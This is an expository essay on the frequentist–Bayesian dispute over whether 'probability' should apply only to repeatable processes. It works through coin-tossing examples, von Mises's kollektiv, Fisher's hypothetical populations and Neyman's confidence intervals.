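# Whether "Probability" Should Be Reserved for Repeatable Sampling Processes: The Frequentist–Bayesian Dispute

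## The question and the mathematics it needs

Frequentists and Bayesians have long disagreed, in statistics and philosophy, about what can have a probability. For example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias ten times and gets seven heads. The bias, θ (theta), is the probability of heads for that coin and that way of tossing it, so a fair coin has θ = 0.5. Both camps accept that if θ = 0.5, the probability of seven heads in ten tosses is 0.117. Bayesians will also assign a probability to the claim that θ is above 0.5. Many frequentists say there is no such number, because θ is a fixed fact about the coin and the tossing, and it stays the same however many times the coin is tossed.

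The dispute goes back to 1763, when a friend of the English minister Thomas Bayes published the theorem now named after Bayes. In *A 250-Year Argument*, the statistician Bradley Efron (2013) describes the twentieth century as mostly frequentist, especially in applied work, and the twenty-first as a time of strong Bayesian revival. Efron adds that, unlike most philosophical arguments, this one has practical consequences, because the two camps analyse data differently.

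### What the axioms leave open

The two camps share their mathematics. The usual starting point is a short monograph of 1933 by the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, which appeared in English as Kolmogorov (1950), *Foundations of the Theory of Probability*. It begins with a set of elementary possibilities. For ten tosses these could be the 1,024 different sequences of heads and tails. An event is any collection of them, so "seven heads" is the collection of all sequences with exactly seven heads in them. For a finite set of possibilities, the axioms that deal with probability itself come down to this:

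- Every event A has a number P(A), which is never negative.
- The event that contains all the possibilities has the number 1.
- If A and B cannot both happen, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

The conditional probability of A given B is defined as P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), as long as P(B) is above zero.

The axioms don't specify what a probability is a probability *of*. Kolmogorov wrote that what the elements of the set represent "is of no importance" to the pure mathematics, and that any axiomatic theory has an unlimited number of concrete interpretations. Some of these have nothing to do with chance or belief. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) points out, mass, length and area all satisfy the axioms once the total is set to 1. If a field is divided into plots, each plot's share of the area is a "probability" in the formal sense. The function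 that assigns 1 to every true sentence and 0 to every false one also satisfies the axioms. On that reading "θ is above 0.5" has a probability of either 1 or 0, but this doesn't help anyone who doesn't already know θ. The axioms also place almost no restrictions on the starting probabilities. For a coin, P(heads) = 0.5 and P(heads) = 0.9 are both allowed.

So the axioms don't settle the dispute, though each camp can find passages that suit it in Kolmogorov's book. To connect the theory with experiments, Kolmogorov assumed that a set of conditions can be repeated any number of times, and that in a long run the share of repetitions in which an event A occurs will almost certainly be close to a number P(A). That is a frequentist's reading, and Kolmogorov credited much of it to Richard von Mises, who in *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics* confined the theory to "mass phenomena and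 repetitive events". A few pages later in his own book, Kolmogorov proves Bayes's theorem and remarks that people often call the events in it "hypotheses" and speak of their "a priori" probabilities.

### From a model to a likelihood

Deriving the figure of 0.117 from the axioms requires a generative model, which is a formal description of how the data arise. Once its parameters have definite values, the model assigns a probability to every possible outcome. An outcome is the result of one run of the process, in this case the number of heads. A parameter is a fixed number in the model, and its value is usually unknown.

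An example from Delaunoy's (2024) *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, a doctoral thesis on statistical methods for scientific simulators, shows the difference between an outcome and a parameter. An experimenter drops a feather from a known height and times the fall. Measurement error makes the times scatter around a value that depends on g, the strength of gravity. The times are outcomes, which differ from drop to drop. The parameter is g, and no one can design an experiment in which g itself varies from trial to trial.

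The coin's model has a single parameter, θ, and rests on two assumptions. Every toss has the same probability θ of heads, and the tosses are independent, so that their probabilities multiply. Take one particular sequence with seven heads, say HHTHHHTHTH. Its probability is θ^7 (1 − θ)^3, with a factor θ for each head and a factor 1 − θ for each tail. There are 120 such sequences, since there are 120 ways to choose which three of the ten tosses come up tails. No two of them can happen together, so the third axiom allows their probabilities to be added:

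P(7 heads | θ) = 120 θ^7 (1 − θ)^3

At θ = 0.5 this is 120/1,024, or 0.117. At θ = 0.7 it is 0.267.

There are two ways to use such a formula. If we hold θ fixed and let the number of heads run from 0 to 10, changing the exponents and the count of sequences to match, we get an ordinary probability distribution, whose eleven values add up to 1. If we instead hold the data fixed at the seven heads observed and let θ vary, we get the *likelihood* of θ, a term the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced to distinguish this quantity from probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) calls the choice of term unfortunate, and the two words do mean nearly the same thing in everyday English.

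For seven heads in ten tosses, the likelihood rises from 0.009 at θ = 0.3 to 0.117 at 0.5 and a peak of 0.267 at 0.7, then falls to 0.057 at 0.9. The data are therefore about 2.3 times as probable if the bias is 0.7 as if it is 0.5. It doesn't follow that a bias of 0.7 is itself 2.3 times as probable as a bias of 0.5. Cowan and Lista (2025) warn in *Statistics*, the chapter on statistical methods in the Particle Data Group's review for physicists, that the likelihood is not a probability density for θ. A density must enclose an area of exactly 1, and the area under 120 θ^7 (1 − θ)^3 between θ = 0 and θ = 1 is 1/11. Multiplying the curve by 11 would make the area 1, but treating the result as a density for θ requires the further assumption that every value of θ was equally probable before the tosses.

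### Bayes's theorem and a bag of coins

The likelihood is based on the probability of the data given a hypothesis, but after ten tosses most people want the probability of a hypothesis given the data. *Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation* (2025) uses this difference to distinguish the two camps, with frequentist inference dealing with the distribution of the data given the parameters and Bayesian inference with the distribution of the parameters given the data.

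A conditional probability and its inverse can differ greatly, even when both are calculated from head counts. The encyclopedia's article on Bayes's theorem uses the example of a randomly chosen American alive at the start of 2000. About 16.6 million Americans were 75 or older, and 1.36 million of them died that year, out of 2.4 million deaths at all ages. The probability that the person died, given that he or she was 75 or older, is 1.36/16.6, or 8%. The probability that the person was 75 or older, given that he or she died, is 1.36/2.4, or 57%.

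Bayes's theorem converts one direction into the other. It takes two lines to derive. By the definition of conditional probability, P(A and B) equals P(A | B) P(B), and it also equals P(B | A) P(A). Set these equal, divide by P(B), and write H for a hypothesis and D for the data in place of A and B:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) P(H) / P(D)

P(H) is the probability of the hypothesis before the data come in, called the prior, and P(H | D) is its probability afterward, called the posterior. P(D | H) is the likelihood. P(D) is the overall probability of the data, found by multiplying each rival hypothesis's prior by its likelihood and adding the products.

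Now suppose the coin came out of a bag. In the bag 90% of the coins are fair and 10% have θ = 0.8. Someone draws a coin at random, tosses it ten times and gets seven heads. How probable is it that the coin is one of the biased ones? The likelihood is 0.117 for a fair coin and 0.201 for a biased one, so the theorem gives

(0.1 × 0.201) / (0.1 × 0.201 + 0.9 × 0.117) = 0.16

The probability of a biased coin has risen from 10% to about 16%. A reader who distrusts the formula can get the same answer by counting. Imagine 10,000 rounds, each with a fresh draw from the full bag and ten tosses. The average results are these:

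| Coin drawn | Rounds | Rounds with exactly seven heads |
|---|---|---|
| Fair (θ = 0.5) | 9,000 | 1,055 |
| Biased (θ = 0.8) | 1,000 | 201 |
| Either | 10,000 | 1,256 |

Of the 1,256 rounds with seven heads, 201 (16%) involve a biased coin. The rise is small because seven heads is not unusual for a fair coin and fair coins are much more common in the bag.

A frequentist accepts all of this, because drawing from the bag is part of a process that anyone can repeat and every number in the table is a share of rounds. The particle physicist Louis Lyons (2013), in *Bayes and Frequentism*, writes that the theorem "is not controversial" and that frequentists will use it whenever the probabilities in it are genuine frequentist ones. The two camps agree on the arithmetic but interpret the answer differently. A strict frequentist takes the 16% as a fact about the whole run of rounds that yield seven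 heads. A Bayesian also takes it as a credence, a degree of belief from 0 to 1, about the one coin now on the table.

Efron had a real case with the same structure. A friend who was expecting twin boys asked how likely they were to be identical. Her doctor had told her that a third of twin births are identical, so the prior odds were one to two. These odds come from the population of twin births, as the earlier ones came from the bag. Identical twins are always of the same sex and fraternal twins only half the time, so learning that both were boys favours "identical" by two to one. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives even odds.

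If somebody finds a coin in the street, tosses it ten times and gets seven heads, the likelihoods are the same as before, but Bayes's theorem also needs a prior, and there is no longer a bag whose contents would supply one. Efron thinks the whole controversy is about using the theorem without genuine prior experience, and that there would be none if such experience were always available. Lyons reports a different objection, that the prior and the posterior are both probabilities of parameter values, which frequentists do not allow at all. The difficulty of choosing a prior is a further complication. Good evidence about the found coin would therefore resolve the problem Efron describes, but not the objection Lyons reports, which rules out giving the coin's parameter a probability whatever the evidence.

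### Three questions and the restriction

People on both sides often argue about several things at once, and it helps to pull them apart.

One question is whether "the probability that θ is above 0.5" means anything for a coin that was not drawn from a bag. Delaunoy reports the frequentist view in its strong form, that it would "make no sense" to assign a probability to g. Cowan and Lista, more carefully, write only that frequentist statistics does not *define* a probability for a hypothesis or a parameter, which does not imply that such a probability is nonsense. Bayesians answer that the phrase does have a meaning and describes how strongly someone believes, or should believe, that the coin favours heads.

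A separate question is whether degrees of belief, even if they make perfect sense, should be called "probability". Vervoort (2026), in *A unified interpretation of probability*, a present-day defence of the frequency view, holds that numerical probability exists only for events that can recur in similar conditions and whose relative frequencies stabilize as the number of trials grows. When people speak of "the probability" that a person will do something, Vervoort prefers, in a footnote, to call this "likelihood" and keep "probability" for the concept that obeys the mathematical theory. But "likelihood" already has the technical meaning described above, and obeying the axioms doesn't distinguish the two views, since Bayesians require degrees of belief to obey them too. Vervoort's requirement that events be repeatable is what excludes the Bayesian use. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026)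 adopts the opposite rule, from a 1981 paper by Kaplan and Garrick. It uses "frequency" for the results of repeated experiments, real or imagined, and "probability" for degrees of belief.

Another question, that of guidance, is which numbers a person should rely on when drawing conclusions from data. Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"*, an entry in an online reference work, describes an imagined frequentist who would gladly take a generous bet on a presidential election but wants personal odds kept out of scientific journals, on the grounds that nobody can build a scientific consensus on opinions. This person evidently finds the odds meaningful enough to bet on and objects only to their use in journals. Conversely, a statistician could be happy to speak of the probability of a hypothesis and still prefer, for published work, a method with a known rate of error over many uses.

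Because people can combine the answers in these ways, an argument that settles one question may leave the others where they were. The proposal at the centre of the dispute, called *the restriction* from here on, is in the first place an answer to the question about the word:

> "Probability" is to be used only for outcomes of a specified process that can be sampled again and again.

The process has to be *specified* because what counts as an outcome depends on where the process begins. If it begins with drawing a coin from the bag, "the coin is biased" is an outcome and has a probability, but if it begins with a particular coin already in hand, the bias is a parameter and has no probability. It has to be possible to sample the process *repeatedly*, but nobody needs to have done so; ten tosses, or even one, will do. The rule covers only *outcomes*, so it allows a probability for "seven heads,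 if θ = 0.5" but not for "θ is above 0.5".

Someone who follows the restriction can still estimate θ at 0.7, report that the data are 2.3 times as probable if θ is 0.7 as if it is 0.5, and say that the coin looks biased. But they can't assign a probability to the claim that this coin favours heads. Even after 7,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, when hardly anyone would doubt the claim, it would still have no probability under the restriction.

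## Probability as a property of repeatable processes

The view that probability applies only to repeatable processes has two main versions. In one, the probability of heads is the share of heads in a very long series of tosses. In the other, it belongs to a formal model of the tossing, which may fit the results well or badly.

In *The Logic of Chance* (1866), the English logician John Venn argued that probability applies only to long series whose members vary unpredictably one by one but show steady proportions when taken together. Frequentists of that century never said precisely what they meant by a long run. According to an EBSCO reference article, the economist John Maynard Keynes regretted in 1921 that he could find no careful analysis of the frequency theory to criticise. Richard von Mises had already begun to publish one in 1919.

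### Von Mises's kollektiv

Von Mises started from an endless sequence of results, such as coin tosses recorded as 1 for heads and 0 for tails. He called the sequence a *kollektiv* if it met two conditions, convergence and randomness.

The relative frequency of heads is the share of tosses so far that landed heads. It converges to a limit p if, however small a margin we choose, it eventually stays within that margin of p.

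Convergence alone is not enough. The sequence 0 1 0 1 0 1 ..., where 1 means heads, has a limiting frequency of 0.5, but anyone who bet on heads at every second toss would always win. Von Mises therefore added a randomness condition, which requires that no *place selection* change the limit. A place selection is a rule for keeping some tosses and skipping others. It may use a toss's position and the earlier results, but not the result of the toss itself. *Roots of Randomness*, a study of von Mises's theory, gives the examples of betting only on tosses whose number is prime, only after nine heads in a row, or only when a second, unconnected coin lands heads. In a kollektiv, the limiting frequency of heads among the chosen tosses is still p. Von Mises based the randomness condition on the experience that all gambling systems had failed, and compared it to the law of physics that rules out perpetual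 motion.

If a sequence meets both conditions, p is the probability of heads in that kollektiv. The rule for multiplying probabilities then follows. By the randomness condition, a share p of the tosses that come straight after a head are also heads. Since the tosses that follow a head make up a share p of the whole sequence, two heads in a row occur with frequency p × p. So the independence of tosses, which the coin's generative model assumed, is here a consequence of randomness. If the sequence is cut into blocks of ten, similar steps show that the limiting share of blocks with seven heads is 120 p^7 (1 − p)^3. The figure of 0.117 for a fair coin is then the limiting share of such blocks in an endless series. According to von Mises, every problem in probability theory consists of deriving some limiting frequencies from others that are known or supposed.

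On von Mises's definition, the next toss taken by itself has no probability, and neither does a single block of ten tosses that somebody has just made. *Critical Notices*, a review in the philosophical journal *Mind* of von Mises's main book on the subject, illustrates this with a die. It makes sense to ask for the probability of a six with that die, but not how probable it is that the reviewer, about to throw, will get a six this time. Von Mises agreed, and added that one event can belong to several kollektivs with different limits, which is one version of the reference class problem. He was therefore stricter than the restriction, which allows a probability for the outcome of a single run.

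### The argument for a narrow word

Von Mises's reason for confining the word to such sequences comes down to a short argument:

1. A term in an exact science needs a rule that ties it to observation, so that people can measure what it stands for.
2. For probability, only repeatable phenomena supply such a rule, which is to count relative frequencies in long series.
3. So in exact science "probability" applies only to repeatable phenomena.

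Von Mises defended his definition of probability by comparing it with definitions in physics. In a 1940 address, he pointed out that everyday uses of "energy" don't match the physicist's definition, which is no less valuable for that because it was never meant to cover them. His book, translated as *Probability, Statistics and Truth*, makes the same comparison with "work". *Critical Notices* reports his view that it is hopeless to look for one definition that covers all the everyday senses of "probability" and also picks out something measurable. He starts instead where calculation already succeeds, in games of chance, insurance and parts of physics. He treats the credibility of witnesses as a borderline case and places the truth of a historical narrative outside the theory. In the closing pages of the English version, he openly describes this procedure as restricting the everyday meaning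 of "probability".

In his best-known example, von Mises "positively" declined to apply the theory to the question of whether Napoleon was a historical person or a solar myth. He said this was an isolated fact, not part of a sequence of repeated observations. The bias of a coin found in the street is also an isolated fact because, unlike the bias of a coin drawn from a bag, it doesn't belong to a series of biases.

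The comparison with energy shows that scientists may narrow the meaning of a borrowed word, but not that the discarded senses can't be measured. Nobody has developed a calculus for energy in the sense that a tired child lacks it, but Bayesians have developed one for degrees of belief and propose to measure them by bets. The dispute is therefore about the word "only" in the second premise. The success of casinos and insurers is good evidence that frequencies provide a way to measure probability, but it can't rule out other ways. Even if the argument succeeds, its conclusion is only about scientific vocabulary and doesn't imply that people talk nonsense when they call an isolated fact probable.

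### Finite tosses and infinite sequences

The claim that frequencies tie probability to observation also has a problem. A limit is a property of an endless sequence, but every real sequence of tosses stops, and any finite beginning is compatible with any limit. After 7,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, the limiting frequency of heads could still be 0.2 if heads came up less often in later tosses.

Von Mises replied that every real straight line is finite too, yet geometry uses infinite lines, and the notion of parallels depends on them. *Roots of Randomness* defends him on similar grounds, saying that infinite kollektivs were a technical convenience and that he wanted the theory judged by its predictions about finite series.

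The analogy is a fair defence of idealisation in general, but a surveyor who treats a stretched string as part of a straight line can measure how far the string departs from it. Ten thousand tosses put no bound on the limiting frequency unless one assumes that they are a typical stretch of the sequence, and "typical" is hard to define without using the word "probable". Some writers fill the gap with the law of large numbers, the theorem that in a long series a large difference between the relative frequency and p is very improbable, and add that very improbable events don't happen in practice. According to *Roots of Randomness*, von Mises answered that this already gives a frequency meaning to probabilities near 0 and 1, and asked why one should not do the same for all the others from the start. He was content to accept the stability of frequencies as a brute fact of experience. That is reasonable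 for coins and dice, where long series exist, but less so for one of his own examples, the probability that a man of 40 survives to 41. The reviewer in *Mind* objected that each man can die only once, and doubted that anyone could legitimately extend the class of Englishmen who turned 40 in 1937 to infinity.

Limiting frequencies also fail to match the standard mathematics exactly. In Kolmogorov's full theory, the probability that some event in an infinite list of exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities. Van Fraassen (1977), in *Relative Frequencies*, gives a simple case where limiting frequencies break this rule. Let A(1) be an event that happens only on day 1, A(2) one that happens only on day 2, and so on. Each happens once in an endless run of days, so each has a limiting frequency of 0, and these sum to 0. But some A(n) happens every day, which has a frequency of 1.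 Van Fraassen concludes that probability, as the standard theory defines it, can't simply be limiting relative frequency. But the problem cannot arise for the 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses, and van Fraassen also proves that for any list of probabilities that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, some possible long run has exactly those frequencies.

The randomness condition drew the most criticism. Critics said that it contradicts itself, because one of the possible lists of positions contains exactly the positions where heads fall, and a gambler who followed it would see only heads. Von Mises rejected this objection because such a rule uses the results that a place selection must ignore. The statistician Abraham Wald later proved that no contradiction arises if the place selections are fixed in advance and form a countable set, meaning one whose members can be numbered first, second,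 third and so on. Infinitely many sequences then satisfy both conditions. This satisfied von Mises, since any real calculation needs only a few selections.

The French mathematician Jean Ville found a deeper problem in the 1930s. For any countable set of place selections, he constructed a sequence that has a limiting frequency of 0.5 and passes every test in the set, but in which the share of heads never drops below 0.5. In a long enough run of real fair coin tosses, the lead switches repeatedly between heads and tails, so Ville's sequence doesn't behave like coin tossing. A gambler could also win unlimited amounts from it by varying the stakes, a strategy that place selections can't represent because they only specify when to bet. Ville thus showed that von Mises was wrong to treat his randomness condition as equivalent to the failure of all gambling systems.

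Von Mises said he accepted Ville's theorem but did not see it as an objection. *Roots of Randomness* largely takes his side, arguing that nobody observes an infinite sequence and that his conditions suffice for every problem about finite ones. It concedes the point about gambling but considers it unimportant. Most probabilists disagreed with von Mises, and they preferred Kolmogorov's axioms after Maurice Fréchet presented the objections together at a conference in Geneva in 1937. Ville's theorem matters less to the restriction itself than its reputation suggests. It shows that von Mises's definition of a random sequence is too weak, but a frequentist can adopt a stronger definition, or none, and still reserve "probability" for repeatable processes.

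### Probability inside a model

Ronald Fisher defined probability without kollektivs. In *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, Fisher (1922) wrote that statistics aims to reduce a mass of data to a few numbers that hold the relevant information. The statistician does this by constructing a "hypothetical infinite population" and treating the data as a random sample from it. A probability is a share of this imagined population. If a die has a one-sixth probability of showing a five, then exactly one-sixth of an infinite number of throws would be fives, "with the die in its original condition". The ten tosses are likewise a sample from an imagined infinity of tosses, and θ is the share of heads in it.

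Fisher's definition avoids some of the trouble with limits because it makes no prediction about any actual series. A real die wears out, and Fisher remarked that his definition does not falsely assume otherwise. But it loosens the link with observation on which von Mises's argument depended. No one can count the members of an imagined population, so someone has to judge whether it suits the data. Fisher acknowledged this, writing that every practical statistician must frequently ask, "Of what population is this a random sample?" He left practitioners to choose the model's form, subject to tests of how well the model fits.

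Kass (2011), in *Statistical Inference*, places probabilities in a "theoretical world" of models and data in the real one. A scientist who draws a conclusion assumes that the two are reasonably well aligned. Kass takes Fisher's word "hypothetical" to mean much the same as "theoretical". If a real chance mechanism must have produced the data, then probability applies only to "a rather small part of the real world", namely actual random sampling and the phenomena of statistical and quantum physics. One of his examples is an experiment published in 1942, in which people in a darkened room reported whether they had seen very faint flashes of light. Statisticians routinely fit a probability model to such answers, even though no one drew them at random from a population of yeses and noes.

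If a "specified process" has to be a real chance mechanism, the restriction disallows much of the statistics that frequentists themselves do. If a useful model is enough, it is not obvious why the model cannot include a probability distribution for θ. Kass, who regards both schools' methods as legitimate, counts a Bayesian's prior as part of the model. A frequentist can reasonably answer that more tosses can show that a model of the tosses is wrong, for instance if long runs of heads turn up too often, but the found coin has only one θ, so a distribution for θ cannot be checked against a series of θs. This answer still relies on repeatability, in the sense of repeated opportunities to test the model.

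In *Frequentist Inference without Repeated Sampling*, Vos and Holbert (2019) try to interpret probability without relying on repetition. They treat a probability as a proportion, like the share of balls of one colour in an urn, and require only a single random draw. In a televised poker final, six of the 44 unseen cards would have won the hand for one player, so his chance was 6/44, or 14%, whether or not he imagined replaying the hand. Their scientific example is a trial in which 30 of 60 patients, chosen at random, receive treatment A and the other 30 receive treatment B. Twenty-five do well on A and 17 on B. If the choice of treatment made no difference to any patient, the same 42 would have done well however the investigators had divided the group. In 4.7% of all possible divisions, the two treatments would then differ by at least as much as they did in the trial. On their view, that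 figure is a probability because the investigators made a single random choice among the divisions.

For a fair coin, one can imagine an urn holding one ball for each possible sequence of ten tosses. If the probability of heads, θ, is 0.7, one can instead imagine drawing ten times from an urn with seven balls marked "heads" and three marked "tails", putting the ball back each time. Of the ten billion possible series of draws, about 2.67 billion contain exactly seven heads, a proportion of 0.267.

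Vos and Holbert's approach suits someone who cares about a single hand or trial, and it shows that frequentist calculations do not depend on endless future repetitions. But it still assumes that every ball is equally likely to be drawn. Von Mises had already raised this problem with the older definition of probability as a share of "equally possible" cases. He argued that the definition is circular because "equally possible" can only mean "equally probable". He also thought it artificial to divide the throws of a loaded die into equal cases that nobody has ever identified. For cards and randomised trials, the justification for assuming equal likelihood is that someone shuffled or drew lots properly. What makes a shuffle or toss proper depends on the physical process, which physicists and statisticians have studied in detail for coins.

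### What a coin's bias belongs to

Adding weight to one side of a coin does not bias it if the coin is flipped in the air and caught in the hand. "You Can Load a Die, But You Can't Bias a Coin" (Gelman and Nolan, 2002) makes this point. A flipped coin turns about its centre of mass at a nearly constant rate, so each face points upward about half the time, wherever the weight is. Whether it shows heads depends on when the hand stops it. However, a bent coin can favour one side, and so can a coin spun on a table. A found coin with θ = 0.7 would have to be badly bent, or its owner would have to be doing something other than an ordinary flip.

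Nor is there anything random in the flight itself. In 1986 the mathematician Joseph Keller analysed an idealised coin that starts heads up, turns end over end and lands without bouncing, an analysis that Physics Today's *Probability physics and the coin toss* summarises. Let u be the upward speed, ω (omega) the rate of spin and g the strength of gravity. The coin is in the air for a time 2u/g and turns through an angle of 2uω/g. It lands heads if that angle is within a quarter-turn of a whole number of turns. The borders between heads and tails are therefore at

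ω = (2n ± 1/2) πg / 2u, for n = 0, 1, 2, ...

On a chart of a coin toss's speed against its spin, heads and tails form alternating strips. At 2 metres per second, an extra 1.2 turns per second is enough to change heads into tails. The strips get narrower as the toss gets more vigorous, and no human hand is steady enough to stay within one. Any smooth spread of speeds and spins then covers heads and tails about equally, which gives each a probability of one half. A machine that repeated a toss exactly would get the same face every time.

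Real coins also wobble. Persi Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery calculated in 2007 that the wobble keeps the starting face upward slightly longer, so a coin should land on the side it started from about 51% of the time. Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues tested this in *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (2023) by filming 48 people flipping coins of 44 kinds a total of 350,757 times. The coins landed on their starting side 178,079 times, or 50.8%. The excess over one half is about nine times the standard deviation expected by chance for that many flips. Heads came up 50.0% of the time.

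Individual tossers' same-side shares ranged from 48.7% to 60.1%, while the kinds of coin barely differed in their tendency to land heads. The same-side effect faded as people tossed more, possibly because of practice, though Bartoš and colleagues cannot rule out tiredness or waning attention. Another weakness is that the tossers knew what the experiment was testing, but leaving out the four people with the highest same-side shares only lowered the overall share to 50.6%.

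These results are hard to reconcile with von Mises's claim that the probability of a six is a physical property of the die, like its weight. The person tossing an ordinary coin affected the results more than the coin did. If the tosser with the 60.1% rate maintained it and always started heads up, the probability of seven heads in ten tosses of the same coin would be 0.216 instead of 0.117.

The experiment also shows how easily a familiar sequence can fail to be a kollektiv. To simplify their records, the tossers started each flip with the same side up as the last one had landed. Tosses that follow a head therefore start heads up, and about 50.8% of them should be heads, against 50.0% overall. Keeping only these tosses is a place selection, and it changes the frequency, so by von Mises's convention the 50.0% in these records is a relative frequency but not a probability. His theory can deal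 with such chains by reducing them to proper kollektivs, for example by treating the flips that start heads up as a separate series. But if the effect fades with practice, the frequency of heads drifts even in that series.

Bending a coin can change its bias, but the bias isn't a property of the coin alone. Nor is it a property of a toss described in full physical detail, because that description would determine the result and leave only probabilities of 0 and 1. Some philosophers ascribe the bias to the whole arrangement of coin and tosser, as a disposition they call a propensity. On any of these accounts, someone has to specify which conditions stay the same from toss to toss and which may vary. For example, flipping a coin from a randomly chosen starting side and flipping it from heads up are different processes with different values of θ, the probability of heads, and the coin doesn't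 determine which process to study.

Bayesians can fairly point out that frequentists also rely on judgement when they decide which trials count as the same. But this judgement is limited to choosing and describing the process. It doesn't set the value of θ, and others can repeat the process to test a claimed value, as Bartoš and colleagues did with the prediction of 51%. For the found coin, seven heads in ten flips are evidence about that coin as this person flips it. Someone who spins it on a table instead is estimating a different parameter.

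## Confidence levels: frequentist statements about a fixed parameter

Someone who accepts the restriction can't say how probable it is that the found coin's bias lies between, say, 0.35 and 0.93. In the 1930s the Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman worked out a substitute. His method gives a range for θ after every experiment, and these ranges contain the true value at a known rate. That rate is a frequency over repeated uses of the method, so a frequentist may call it a probability. Neyman called such a range a *confidence interval* in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* (1937).

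### An interval for seven heads in ten

Before tossing the coin, we choose which numbers of heads to count as compatible with each possible value of θ. The only requirement is that, if θ has that value, the probability of getting a compatible number is at least 95%.

There are many ways to choose. The Clopper–Pearson method, which C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934, removes outcomes from both ends of the list. It drops the highest numbers of heads for as long as their combined probability is no more than 2.5%, and then does the same with the lowest. For a fair coin, nine or ten heads have a combined probability of 1.1%, and adding eight would raise it to 5.5%. So nine and ten go, and by symmetry so do nought and one, which leaves two to eight. Here are the lists for five values of θ:

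| If θ is | Compatible numbers of heads | Probability of getting one of them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 to 6 | 98.9% |
| 0.5 | 2 to 8 | 97.9% |
| 0.7 | 4 to 10 | 98.9% |
| 0.9 | 7 to 10 | 98.7% |
| 0.95 | 8 to 10 | 98.8% |

Now we toss the coin, get seven heads, and keep every θ in the table whose list includes seven. That keeps 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and rejects 0.3 and 0.95. Doing this for all values of θ gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.35 to 0.93. If θ were below 0.35, seven or more heads would be too improbable, and if it were above 0.93, seven or fewer would be.

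To see why this works, suppose θ is 0.5. The interval will contain 0.5 exactly when the number of heads is on the list for 0.5, which has a probability of 97.9%. The same reasoning applies to every other value, so whatever θ is, the method has a probability of at least 95% of producing an interval that contains it. This probability is the method's *coverage*. It can't be exactly 95% for every θ because the number of heads must be a whole number. *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics* (Neyman, 1977) suggests asking for "at least" the chosen level in such cases.

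The interval for seven heads in ten tosses includes 0.5, so that result doesn't rule out a fair coin. Seven thousand heads in 10,000 tosses would give an interval of roughly 0.69 to 0.71, and a frequentist could then assert that the coin favours heads.

### Why Neyman gave the finished interval no probability

In his 1937 paper, Neyman tells the practical statistician to perform the experiment, calculate the two limits, and state that the parameter lies between them. These steps form a repeatable process, and each repetition produces a statement that is either true or false. A 95% confidence level is the probability that the process produces a true statement.

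The repetitions can be entirely different problems. Neyman imagines a statistician who deals with a thousand of them, each with its own parameter and model. If every interval has the same coverage, the share of true statements will approach that figure. In 1977 he was still complaining about colleagues who thought that error rates make sense only for someone who tests the same hypothesis again and again. His argument is a good answer to the worry that nobody will ever repeat the ten tosses of the found coin, because statisticians calculate intervals every day and the guarantee applies to all of them taken together.

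Neyman thought nothing random was left once the limits had been calculated as 0.35 and 0.93. The limits are fixed, θ is fixed, and θ either lies between them or doesn't. Neyman shows that putting observed numbers into the formula for coverage can produce a false statement. With limits of 1 and 3 and a true value of 5, it would read "the probability that 5 lies between 1 and 3 is 0.95", when the probability is 0. With a true value of 2, the probability is 1. His earlier paper compares the statistician to the owner of a roulette bank, who knows how often the bank will win whatever the gamblers bet on, but can't use the ball stopping at number 1 to guess where they put their money.

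This argument depends on what "probability" means, and Neyman said so. His example of an unknown constant was the average income of Londoners in 1935. He wrote that any calculation giving it a probability between 0 and 1 of lying in some range must be wrong or else "based on some theory of probability other than the one considered here". He named Harold Jeffreys's Bayesian theory as one that allows such calculations. In a footnote he called several theories of probability legitimate, much as Euclidean and non-Euclidean geometry both are. So in 1937 Neyman treated the restriction as part of the theory he preferred and didn't try to impose it on everyone who used the word.

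Another reason not to treat confidence levels as probabilities, which Bayesians also have to accept, is that two 90% intervals from the same data may not overlap. In an example from Neyman's 1977 paper, a computer draws ten numbers uniformly at random between 0 and an unknown θ. One 90% interval runs from 1.54 to 2.86 times their average. Another runs from the largest number to 1.26 times it. Neyman simulated 100 such experiments, and each method was right about 90% of the time. Suppose the ten numbers average 30 and the largest is 100. The intervals are then 46 to 86 and 100 to 126. If each had a 90% probability of containing θ, the addition axiom would give a 180% probability that θ lies in one or the other, because they don't overlap. The interval from 46 to 86 is certainly wrong, because θ can't be smaller than the largest number drawn. Neyman knew that two competent statisticians could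 contradict each other like this. He advised people who use statisticians' results to compare the long-run properties of the methods and make an informed choice.

Von Mises understood the guarantee similarly but disliked calling θ a constant. He pictured someone repeatedly choosing an urn from a supply with different values of θ, then drawing a number from it. If we say each time that θ lies within the limits, we will be right at the stated rate, whatever the mixture of urns. He concluded that confidence intervals and Bayes's theorem don't conflict, since they deal with different series of events.

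The method's great attraction is that its guarantee holds whatever the mixture. *Bayesian Flame*, a forum post by the pseudonymous cousin_it, points out that a frequentist can estimate 100 unrelated quantities and get about 90 of them right without using any priors. The post quotes a dialogue by the statistician Larry Wasserman in which a physicist finds that only 3% of his 95% Bayesian intervals contained the truth. His statistician replies that he had guaranteed coherence (beliefs that fit together), not coverage. A Bayesian commenter answers that frequentists also assume a good deal, since they treat the model of the experiment as known. This is true of the coin example, where the interval from 0.35 to 0.93 loses its guarantee if one toss influences the next.

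### When the data reveal more than the confidence level

Suppose a machine counts the jelly beans in a jar and is always off by one, with equal chances of being one too low or too high. The true number is θ, and the machine counts twice. If it gives 99 and 101, there must be 100 beans. If it gives 101 both times, there could be 100 or 102, so we need a rule for guessing. Let's say we subtract one whenever the two counts match.

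This procedure is right every time the counts differ and half the time when they agree. Since the counts differ in half of all cases, its coverage is 75%. But nobody who has seen the counts would want to quote that figure, because 99 and 101 are enough to determine the answer, while 101 and 101 leave only an even chance of guessing it. *The bad jelly bean counter example*, a teaching handout that takes its example from a 2004 article by the statisticians Bayarri and Berger, uses the machine to explain why a confidence level is not the probability that a particular interval is right.

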